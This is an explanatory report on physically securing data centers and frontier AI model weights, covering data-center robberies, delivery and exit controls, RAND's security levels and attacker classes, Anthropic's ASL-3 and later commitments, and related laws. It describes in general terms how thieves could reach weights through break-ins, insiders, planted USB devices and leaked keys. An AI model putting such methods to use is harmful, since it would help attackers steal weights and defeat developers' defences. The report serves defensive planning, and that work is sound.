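*Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007) reports that criminals broke into a C I Host data center in Chicago four times in just over two years. The company advertised round-the-clock cameras, biometric readers and mantraps there. In September 2005, an intruder cut a hole in a wall. A year later, an intruder held a gun to an employee's head and tied them up. On October 2, 2007, robbers attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers.

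Accounts of the last robbery differ. The company wrote to customers that masked intruders had cut through reinforced walls with a power saw. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*, the company's chief executive, Christopher Faulkner, later said that the robbers had come up a fire escape, waited for the only employee on duty, used his badge and PIN, and forced him to put his finger on the biometric reader. Miner saw plaster dust on the hallway carpet weeks afterwards, which supports the first version. The reader did not malfunction in either version, because the robbers either bypassed it or used an authorized employee's finger.

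In both versions, no guard was at the post. Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, reports the company's view that the thieves probably knew the layout and operations. The company estimated the loss at $15,000, while Faulkner put the replacement cost at $50,000 to $100,000. Afterwards Faulkner replaced the contract guard with an armed one on the company's payroll and trained staff to "fully cooperate" with intruders. This is sensible for their safety, but it lets a robber who captures one employee open every door that the employee can. A site can limit the damage by restricting what one person may open alone, especially at night.

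Two months after the Chicago robbery, three to five men dressed as police officers came to a Verizon Business data center near King's Cross in London at about 9 p.m. They told a staff member that they were investigating reports of people on the roof. Once inside, they tied up five staff members and stole equipment worth more than $4 million, Data Center Knowledge reported. This site had uniformed guards, but the thieves got past them by appearing to be police with a seemingly urgent reason to enter, so nobody insisted on the usual checks.

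A visitor procedure therefore has to cover the emergency services. The person at the desk could call the police on a number already on file while the officers waited outside. In a real fire there may be no time for this, and people could die if a guard delays firefighters. The site can agree with local services in advance how crews will identify themselves and who will accompany them.

These cases are old, and both sites were small compared with a modern training campus. At the time, the president of AFCOM thought robberies were unlikely to become a trend. They have not stopped, though. According to Marx, burglars broke into a data center in Idaho in August 2025 and took equipment that was already due for replacement.

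### Deliveries

Hardware is often easier to steal on the road than inside a building. Fortune (2026) reported in July that investigators had recovered $1.3 million worth of data center equipment from trailers outside Chicago. Recorded cargo thefts of all kinds fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but their average value rose from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000 (Fortune, 2026). Total losses therefore rose by more than a quarter, to almost $1 billion. Electronics made up 22% of the thefts.

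At the site, the main risk is that a delivery brings in something or someone unexpected. Google must approve each truck before it can enter the loading dock, and a guard must be present while staff receive or send a shipment. The dock is a separate room from the rest of the data center. Ontario likewise bars the dock from being part of a security zone. At facilities that need stronger protection, staff must know of each delivery in advance and confirm it before the truck can enter the dock.

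Staff then compare serial numbers with the order and add the items to the inventory. These steps can expose a missing or substituted part, but not one that someone altered before shipping.

### A failed drive

A drive that no longer works may still hold readable data. Google tracks each of its drives by barcode from purchase to destruction. When a drive fails a performance test, staff take it out of the inventory, overwrite it with zeros and check that no data remains. If they can't erase it, they lock it away until they can crush it and shred it into small pieces. According to ServeTheHome, a technology site, staff pass the drives through a two-way locker so the people who handle running machines don't need to enter the destruction room.

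Overwriting works well on magnetic disks but can miss spare memory cells in solid-state drives, so physically destroying solid-state drives is safer. AWS does not let storage media leave its data centers until staff have destroyed or sanitized them using the methods in NIST 800-88, the US guidance on erasing media. Destroying drives on site prevents theft in transit. But suppliers may want failed parts back for analysis or a warranty claim, so a training site has to settle in the purchase contract whether it can destroy them.

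Encryption provides a second defense, since a thief who steals an encrypted drive also needs the key to read it. Destroying encrypted drives is still useful, because a key can leak years later.

### Checks on the way out

A thief who gets into a data center still has to get out with what they stole. Microsoft screens everyone with a metal detector again when they leave the hall, and they pass a final checkpoint at the building exit. Microsoft's *Physical Data Center Security*, an archived post, also recommends searching people and bags in both directions. Metal detectors only trigger above a set threshold. Smaller storage devices contain less metal, and a threshold low enough to catch the smallest ones will also stop many people because of their belt buckles.

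Some equipment has to leave the data center, for example to move to another site. A removal permit lists the item's serial number, its destination and the manager who approved the move. The guard at the exit checks the item against the permit and records its departure. If the guard checks only that a permit exists, a thief can use a real permit for a cheap network switch to take out an expensive one. Equipment can also leave in the trash, and Oracle's standard for suppliers that hold its hardware lists inspection of outgoing trash.

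AWS also requires people to badge out of server rooms, and an alarm sounds if they leave without doing so. Staff can then compare the records of entries and exits. If a badge was used to enter twice with no exit in between, its owner may have lent it to someone or followed a colleague out. If a badge was used to leave but not to enter, its owner probably followed someone in.

John Watters, a security consultant interviewed after the Chicago robbery, suggested comparing door and computer records to find people who swipe into a data center but don't log in to any system within a given time. Watters said that at many companies, separate teams ran the doors and the computers, so nobody would notice the mismatch. But a technician who only replaces cables may never log in, so staff would have to check these cases against the day's work orders.

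Exit checks can catch a stolen chip, server or drive, but not data sent over a network. A 10-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. According to *Data hall risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, a hidden device could also send data out over a nearby wireless network. The agency suggests that owners consider collecting phones at the entrance and keeping a register of authorized devices. AWS's *Data Layer* describes servers that can alert staff to attempts to remove data and shut down automatically after a breach.

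Exit checks also miss tampering unless guards compare what each person brought in with what they take out, because an altered part stays in the rack.

### The door system as a target

Hackers can attack the computers connected to badge readers, locks and cameras. Someone who took over the badge database could create a valid badge, unlock a door or delete the record of an entry. An intruder would then appear authorized to the guards at the door, and comparing the logs afterwards would show nothing wrong.

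*Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (December 2020), by the US government's PACS Modernization Working Group, applies federal computer security controls to electronic door systems. The related systems that run cooling and power are often poorly protected. Marx reports that in 2021 the security firm Phobos Group found more than 98,000 industrial control systems exposed on the internet, including some in data centers, and that many such systems still use the manufacturer's default password.

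NPSA advises against wireless fire detectors because an attacker might trigger one to help with a second attack. A fire alarm can release magnetic locks and send staff out of the building, so a false alarm may unlock doors and distract the guards at the same time.

Ontario treats the rooms where staff monitor alarms and cameras as security zones. At facilities that need stronger protection, the door and camera systems must have uninterrupted emergency power. The province also requires electronic locks to be tested before use, because its building and fire codes did not require this.

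### What the general standards require

*SP 800-53* is a NIST catalog of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many other organizations adopt. Its physical and environmental protection (PE) family covers doors and deliveries, as well as fire, water and temperature. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* (2025) lists the PE controls the university applies, including PE-2 (authorization), PE-3 (access control), PE-6 (monitoring), PE-8 (visitor records) and PE-16 (delivery and removal).

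PE-3 requires an organization to verify each person's authorization before entry, control entry and exit, keep logs, escort visitors and secure its keys. The text, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, lets the organization choose the doors, the devices and the circumstances in which visitors need an escort. The organization may also use guards instead of devices, so a guard with a list of names could meet the same requirement as an iris scanner in a vestibule. PE-16 requires organizations to authorize and record components that enter or leave. It applies even to systems in the lowest of the three impact categories, according to STIG Viewer's *Delivery and Removal*.

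ISO/IEC 22237-6, *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures* (2024), is an international standard for data centers that assigns each space a Protection Class and sets requirements for protecting it against unauthorized access, intrusion, fire and other environmental events. Designers can therefore protect a data hall differently from an office in the same building. An operator's claim to meet the standard gives little information unless it includes the class of each room.

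Ontario's standard is free to read and goes into more detail. It divides a data center into five zones:

| Zone | Typical area | Who may enter | Check at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Parking lot, grounds | Anyone | None |
| Reception | Main entrance | Public, at set hours | Visitors show photo ID and sign in |
| Operations | Offices, corridors | Staff and approved visitors | Electronic access control |
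| Security | Main server floor | Authorized staff and escorted visitors | Electronic access control; second factor recommended |
| High security | Separate room for sensitive processing | Screened staff on a list, and visitors they escort | Second factor mandatory; two people to be considered |

A person should pass through the zones in order, and a design may skip at most one zone. Security and high security zones need walls that run from floor slab to ceiling slab, with no exterior windows. Some facilities need "enhanced safeguards", for example because wider government operations depend on them. These facilities must require a second authentication factor on the main server floor, escort all contractors, and have a 45-meter setback from traffic instead of 10 meters.

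Parts of the standard are unclear or would not suit a training site. Its summary table allows contractors into ordinary security zones without an escort, although the text requires them to follow visitor procedures. A campus like Abilene, which has its own substations and turbines, also cannot follow the standard's advice against building within five kilometers of high-voltage lines or power stations.

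### How the providers compare

The measures that the providers describe mostly go further than these minimums. All four providers ask for two authentication factors at the entrance to the server area, which Ontario only recommends for an ordinary server floor. Microsoft and Google screen people for metal on the way out, while Ontario only suggests turnstiles to discourage the removal of equipment.

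Counting security layers is a poor way to compare data centers. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* lists six: the property boundary, the secure perimeter, the building entrance, the security operations center, the server floor and the room where staff crush drives. A technician can reach the server floor without entering the security operations center or the drive-crushing room, so an intruder headed there faces four layers. Oracle's *Security* requires at least three layers around the company's equipment, but this requirement applies to customers who host that equipment in their own buildings.

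Oracle is unusual in publishing a response target, which is for guards to reach an alarm within 15 minutes. The earlier worked example used the same response time (900 seconds), which was too slow to interrupt anyone. The Alliance Federation's *Physical Security of Data Centres Standard* (2024), which covers Canadian research computing, allows up to 60 minutes. At sites this slow to respond, the records mainly help identify the thief afterwards.

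Access records may also be deleted before anyone discovers tampering. The Canadian research standard requires 30 days of video, while Microsoft and Oracle require at least 90. Ontario keeps visitor logs for two years. Google observes that organizations can take months or years to discover a breach, and tampering is meant to stay hidden. If an operator found an altered machine six months after the tampering, video kept for 90 days would no longer show who had opened the rack.

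It is harder to judge how well the providers follow their own rules. External auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements a year, but the case of C I Host, which advertised mantraps and biometrics, shows that a list of equipment can reveal little about a site. Barratt has talked his way into many data centers and considers only a handful of them well designed. His firm sells security testing, and Marx does not name the sites, so Barratt's experience is a reason to test a training site's doors by having people try to get in, but it can't be used to estimate how many sites would fail.

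## 2024: model weights become the asset to guard

Most data center operators worry first about outages, which cost money but end when the machines come back. A company can't take back a stolen copy of a model's weights, and it may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) examines how an AI developer could prevent such theft, even by one of the world's most capable intelligence services.

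Commercial companies seldom discussed attackers of that kind. General security frameworks let each organization decide which threats to defend against. RAND considers this reasonable when an organization is mainly responsible for its own finances. But if a stolen model could endanger the public, outsiders need to know how secure it is, and companies may define "secure" very differently. The research team, led by Sella Nevo, therefore proposed a common scale.

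### How the team built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two experts on insider threats.

The team used the interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or remove an obstacle to reaching them. It included a vector if a real attack had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of undisclosed cases. Seven involve physical access. Most of the rest exploit software, passwords, suppliers or people.

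The experts then estimated each class of attacker's chance of success with each vector, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with basic defenses. As a rule, a security measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters.

Under this rule, an attack that works 15% of the time is too unlikely to plan for. But if an attacker made five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk.

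The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, spies and what states can do. The physical side of the scale is therefore one of its less certain parts.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the largest operation each could mount. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the class with the same number.

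| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
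| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations rather than the organizations that run them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so the class a developer faces depends on how much a state wants its model.

OC3 includes insiders, although they have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, because defending against either costs about the same. A site built to SL2 is therefore not designed to stop its own technicians.

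Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, the classes identify which attackers a developer should plan for. But unlike it, they don't specify how many armed people might come, or with what weapons and vehicles, so a designer can't use them to estimate whether the guards would win.

### Seven physical ways to reach the weights

The simplest physical attack is to gain direct access to the equipment. In RAND's view, attackers can often do this unless a site has exceptional security. They may break in, pretend to have a reason to be there, or actually have one, as cleaners and repair crews do. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as night janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A capable adversary can also hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself.

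Leaving a portable device for an employee to find and plug in is easier still. In 2008, malware entered US Defense Department systems from a USB device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. A site can counter this by configuring machines to refuse or report unknown devices.

If the site is well guarded, attackers can target laptops and phones elsewhere. Employees' homes and hotel rooms are easier to enter than a data hall, and states can inspect devices at airports.

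Attackers can also hack a site's electronic locks, cameras and alarms. RAND's examples include researchers who copied hotel master keys and activists who got into the live feeds of more than 100,000 security cameras. None of them worked for a state, so the necessary skills are not especially rare.

Some devices protect their keys with hardware designed to resist physical attack. RAND thinks that probably only large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale, including skilled states, learn to defeat this hardware.

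An armed break-in costs far more than a quiet entry and is riskier for the sponsor, because investigators can more easily trace a trained team. RAND envisions agents who would drug or attack guards, but its only example is the 2007 robbery of C I Host in Chicago, and nothing suggests that a state was involved.

Only states and exceptionally large criminal organizations could seize a data center by military force. It would not be difficult for them, but the cost would be enormous and the victim's country would probably retaliate. That risk does not restrain a country's own army. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose own intelligence services may use force against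 a company, which matters to developers choosing where to build.

RAND reports that almost 12% of more than 20,000 data breaches in US government records involved some physical element, though it cautions that the source may define a physical element differently. The figure is also weak evidence about guarded data halls, since many of these cases may have been thefts of laptops or papers. One laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members.

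### Why encryption is not enough

Every level calls for encrypting stored weights. But the chips need decrypted weights for their calculations, so the machines hold them in memory while a model is training or answering questions.

According to RAND, an attacker with physical access to a machine may not need to break its encryption. In a single visit, they can leave behind a device or program that captures a password when an authorized user next logs in, or that copies data whenever the user opens it.

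Large training runs spread the weights over many chips, so an intruder who reaches one machine will usually find only part of the model in its memory, and that part keeps changing. A storage server with saved copies of the whole model is a better target, and so is the system that manages the keys. RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some designs, but doubts that 1% would.

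Keys are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a one-terabyte model is about 30 billion times larger. Size matters when an attacker reads data from the electrical signals, radio waves or sounds that equipment gives off. Many experts think this channel is too slow to leak a whole model, but it can leak a key. Researchers outside the room have extracted decryption keys from a PC with $3,000 worth of equipment. Protection against such leaks is known as TEMPEST.

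Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. A sealed-off part of the chip creates the key and never releases it. It decrypts the weights internally and runs only approved code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, and RAND includes it in SL4. In 2024, however, the versions available for AI chips could help against a hacker who controlled the server's software but did not protect against physical attacks, such as tampering with the chip.

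### Physical measures from SL1 to SL5

Each level adds to the ones below it. The intervals for searches and inspections are RAND's examples, not fixed rules.

| Level | Guards and entry | Equipment and devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights are mainly in a standard cloud provider's guarded data centers | No specific physical measures |
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorized people; staff restrict and log visits | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
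| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas; hourly searches for intruders | Monthly searches for unauthorized devices; machines that hold weights have no less secure uses |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no one person or pair can enter without further approval; paper and digital logs of every entry | No phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby; no untrusted equipment in the room; no view through windows; unneeded ports removed or blocked |
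| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone | Weekly inspections for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices; most communication parts removed or disabled in hardware |

A standard cloud data center already meets the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2, so the extra work starts at SL3. At that level, the developer or a high-end security company, rather than the building's owner, must handle physical security. SL3 also adds tests in which hired experts try to get into the building.

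SL5 requires protection equivalent to a SCIF's, a room or building that the US government accredits for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Armed guards and inspections were available, but the sealed devices that would store and run the weights did not exist. The specification for their casing mistakenly cites level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard with only four levels.

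The main weakness of the physical measures is that they set no response time and no minimum delay for doors or walls. In the earlier path calculation, the hypothetical intruder needed 400 seconds to complete the theft after reaching the fence. If hourly searches began at random moments, one would begin during the intrusion only about 11% of the time. Guards and alarms might catch the intruder sooner, but a site could have every measure listed for SL4 and still respond too late. At SL5, the response-time limits in the US rules for SCIFs partly fill this gap.

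Monthly searches would leave a hidden device in place for about two weeks on average. Weekly searches would cut that to three and a half days.

RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but AI developers have used them to describe their own security. A 2026 standard sets out SL5 in more detail.

### How much physical access matters for theft

Physical theft should probably worry developers less than hackers and insiders. A remote attacker can try many targets without risking arrest at the scene. RAND estimates that even amateurs have a 40–60% chance of getting useful access to an average company through social engineering (tricking staff into helping). It gives a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of success with bribery, and a top-priority state operation more than 80%.

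In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo shows how quickly the risk from insiders adds up. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and their company is 98% sure that each won't leak them. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. SL3 would let only 20 people make copies, which lowers the chance to 33%. To get it down to 5% with 50 people, the company would have to be 99.9% sure of each. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, and nobody can measure trust this precisely, but it shows why reducing access helps. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on how far to go. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

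Guarding a building is also less useful for protecting the know-how behind a model than for protecting its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five attacker classes to new training techniques and design knowledge. The experts consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. An employee can give away a technique in conversation, while stealing the weights requires copying terabytes. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how is also in documents, messages and people's heads.

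Physical access to model weights matters more as network security improves. One SL3 option allows researchers to run their own code on the server that holds the weights, but limits its output to 400 kilobytes an hour. Sending out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 285 years, while a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second could store it in 17 minutes. Such a limit makes getting into the building or recruiting someone who works there much more attractive to a thief.

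Physical, remote and insider attacks also overlap. RAND cites a study that found 17 families of malware, all suspected to be the work of states, that used USB devices to reach networks with no internet connection. Someone had to carry those devices inside, perhaps unknowingly. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden wireless transmitter for $180, and that staff at a technology company would certainly plug in such a cable if they found it on the cable shelf. Banning outside devices is therefore part of network security.

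Isolated networks still need digital defenses. One expert told RAND that tests of secret US government networks find about 300 unintended outside connections a year.

At a site with only SL1 or SL2 protection, extra guards would probably do little to prevent theft of the weights, because hacking or bribery would be easier than breaking in. At SL4 and SL5, where the developer has blocked many of the ways to steal the weights digitally, weak physical security could undo much of that work. Exit searches, device bans and the rule against working alone hinder insiders as well as intruders.

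### Where protection against theft conflicts with uptime

RAND largely does not address sabotage, and some of its measures could make sabotage more damaging. At SL5, staff are not allowed to connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to repair a serious breakdown, so sabotage could keep the system down for longer.

SL5 also forbids any backup way to recover lost keys, because a thief could use it too. If a saboteur destroyed the only key to a model, the developer would lose every copy encrypted with it. Operators of ordinary data centers keep backups to prevent this kind of loss.

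Other measures help against tampering as well as theft. From SL3 up, staff frequently compare the software that protects the weights with a locked reference copy to spot unauthorized changes. RAND notes that developers could extend these checks to the rest of the system.

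## What AI developers have promised and what the law asks

No company has to follow RAND's levels. Developers state their commitments in safety frameworks, which are public documents on how they will handle the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023, so the versions show how one developer's promises about physical security have changed.

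### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these protections. ASL is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

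The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. It covers criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, and states that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes states that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic justified the exclusion in 2025 by arguing that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do.

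ASL-3 also does not cover "sophisticated" insiders or any insider a state has recruited. Anthropic calls insiders sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Until that month, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason for the change. The company was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from a theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. This argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one theft would then give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove.

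It is unclear whether ASL-3 covers data center technicians. A technician who replaces failed parts has daily physical access to machines that process weights, but no permission to read the weights. If "access" means only permission to use the system, technicians are basic insiders and ASL-3 covers them. If it includes physical access, ASL-3 excludes every technician in the hall, and probably the cloud provider's managers too. It would then leave out the people best placed to carry a drive out of the building.

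The only physical attacks Anthropic describes are on offices, where intruders might steal devices, plant surveillance equipment, or force employees to help. It lists the countermeasures in one sentence, naming layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. These are part of a program of more than 100 new controls, most of them digital.

Office security matters because a stolen laptop can give a thief a way into the systems that hold the weights. To limit what a thief could do with one, Anthropic requires employees who need the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that soon expires. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave those systems, though it called these controls preliminary. Neither measure would stop someone from removing a drive from a server. The defenses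 against that would be encryption and the building's exit checks.

Anthropic's partners, such as cloud providers, must apply equivalent controls when they host its models. The report gives nine examples of controls, including code review, audit logs and protection against insiders, but none concerns guards, doors or visitors.

### What later documents kept and dropped

The table lists what Anthropic has published about physical security measures, in order of date.

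| Date | Document | Physical security measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Plans for ASL-3 (non-binding) | Sweeps for hidden surveillance devices; regular sweeps for intruders; tests in which people try to get in |
| May 2025 | RSP version 2.2 | ASL-2: visitor logs and restrictions at offices, regular security training for all staff. ASL-3: "physical security", with no details |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 report | Layered office security, monitoring, guest management, destruction of media |
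| February 2026 | First Risk Report | None among its ten "notable security controls" |
| July 2026 | RSP version 3.4 | None |
| October 2026 | Frontier Safety Roadmap | New goals for data center physical security |

The most specific plans, Anthropic's sweeps and break-in tests, are also the oldest. Anthropic (2026) still hosts them on its policy page, where it calls them non-binding. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described the sweeps simply as something the company had said it would begin. RAND's SL3 includes similar searches and suggests intervals for them, which Anthropic did not. The ASL-3 report, published seven months after the plans, mentioned neither the sweeps nor the break-in tests. Anthropic may well carry them out anyway, but it has not publicly committed to them.

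Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Earlier versions listed required controls for each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. It promised to keep protections for its current models at least as strong as ASL-3, though the specific measures may change.

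The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4 is the only detailed physical standard the policy refers to, and it includes a ban on phones near the equipment and logs of every entry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

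Anthropic has also changed its explanation for excluding the strongest attackers. In 2025, it argued that these attackers would gain little from the model. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer explanation is more useful to outsiders because it describes the company's defenses rather than what attackers would gain.

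Anthropic set aside the physical part of another plan, a small-scale trial of research under extreme security. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of safety targets, shows that in February 2026 the trial was meant to simulate isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work", but judged that it had broadly achieved the goal. Omitting them may make sense in a study of productivity, but it would matter more in real use, because isolating a network gives a thief more reason to enter the building.

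On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added data center physical security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap because it was building more of its own data centers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, but the company publishes updates on whether it meets them.

Anthropic offered $405,000 a year in an undated job advertisement, *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*. The person hired would write the region's physical security policies, manage the companies that supply guards and lead the response to incidents, both at sites Anthropic owns and in colocation buildings. Anthropic described its data center security engineering team as "still in build mode" and sought someone who could work without "mature playbooks". The advertisement is evidence that Anthropic is paying for physical security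 and that much of the program did not yet exist when the job was advertised.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act refers to physical protection most directly. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The developer has this duty even if another company owns the building.

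The act does not define "adequate". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to restrict access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces to staff who need it, and to inspect these places regularly for unauthorized people and devices. These measures resemble RAND's SL3, but the chapter does not specify how often inspections should take place. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same aim.

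Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, but it must still meet the duty in the act and show in some other way that it does.

The code also calls for protection against insiders, without Anthropic's exception for insiders with access to the weights, so it may require more of signatories than ASL-3 does. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed its own policy, so the absence of physical measures from the RSP does not show that the company is breaking European rules.

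California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. The clause doesn't mention buildings. Carrying out a drive with the weights on it would presumably count as an unauthorized transfer, and altering the weights on a server would count as a modification, but cutting the power to a training site would not count as either.

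SB 53 lets a company choose its measures but requires it to follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that commits to monthly sweeps for hidden devices risks a penalty whenever it misses one, while a violation is much harder to prove if the framework mentions only "appropriate physical controls".

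New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring physical measures. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe their administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access to their models, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

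None of these laws sets a response time, a minimum time that doors and walls must delay an intruder, or a number of guards. A developer could satisfy the wording of these laws, as with RAND's SL4, and still respond too late.

### Evidence that developers keep their promises

Outside auditors have examined parts of Anthropic's security. The company holds several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors check that controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. ISO 27001 lists 93 reference controls, 14 of them physical, such as securing entrances and monitoring premises. But a company chooses which parts of its business its ISO 27001 certificate covers, so the certificate could cover an office but not the data centers where the models run.

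Anthropic also hired outside auditors to examine an early design of its ASL-3 controls, and they made what it called important suggestions for improvement. It hires experts to simulate attacks, but describes them as probing its "infrastructure and product", which suggests they test computer systems more than physical security. The company narrowly met its target for security staff. It expected 5–10% of employees to work in security or related roles, and 5.2% did.

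The current policy adds two kinds of outside check. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the protections work. Outside experts may also review nearly unredacted versions of the company's Risk Reports and publish their opinion. This expert review is mandatory when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private. Anthropic will choose reviewers who know how to test models for dangerous abilities. It can divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, but the policy does not require any of them to be able to assess a guard force. GovAI concluded that the Risk Reports and roadmaps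 make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

Self-reporting can reveal failures, though sometimes late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report, describes an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap when it noticed it. The failure did not involve physical security, but it resembles the broken camera at Y-12 because in both cases part of a safeguard that was officially in place did not work.

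Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (May 2025) gives an informal estimate for the industry as a whole. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 possible for American developers, judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have been starting on SL4, while some were still much lower.

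Thiergart pointed out that companies do not publish this information, and she did not explain how she made the estimate. She also wants developers to spend more on security, which might incline her to see gaps. But her work brings her into contact with their security teams, and the estimate may even have been generous. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upward, so any developer that allowed it had not reached SL2. The estimate also covers security as a whole, so a company with excellent network defenses and an ordinary building could seem close to SL3 without meeting RAND's physical requirements for it.

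In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it could not yet defend against the most capable states, so it had not reached the top of RAND's scale. Its stated aim also excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights. RAND expects a developer to defend against such insiders at SL3, so Anthropic's aim fell short of SL3 on that point. This fits Thiergart's earlier estimate, but Anthropic has started new security work since then.

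### Why developers withhold details

Anthropic publishes little detail, and says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections and partly to protect trade secrets. The first concern is reasonable, because a list of camera positions, patrol times or broken sensors would help an intruder choose a path. SB 53 lets companies redact their frameworks to protect security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

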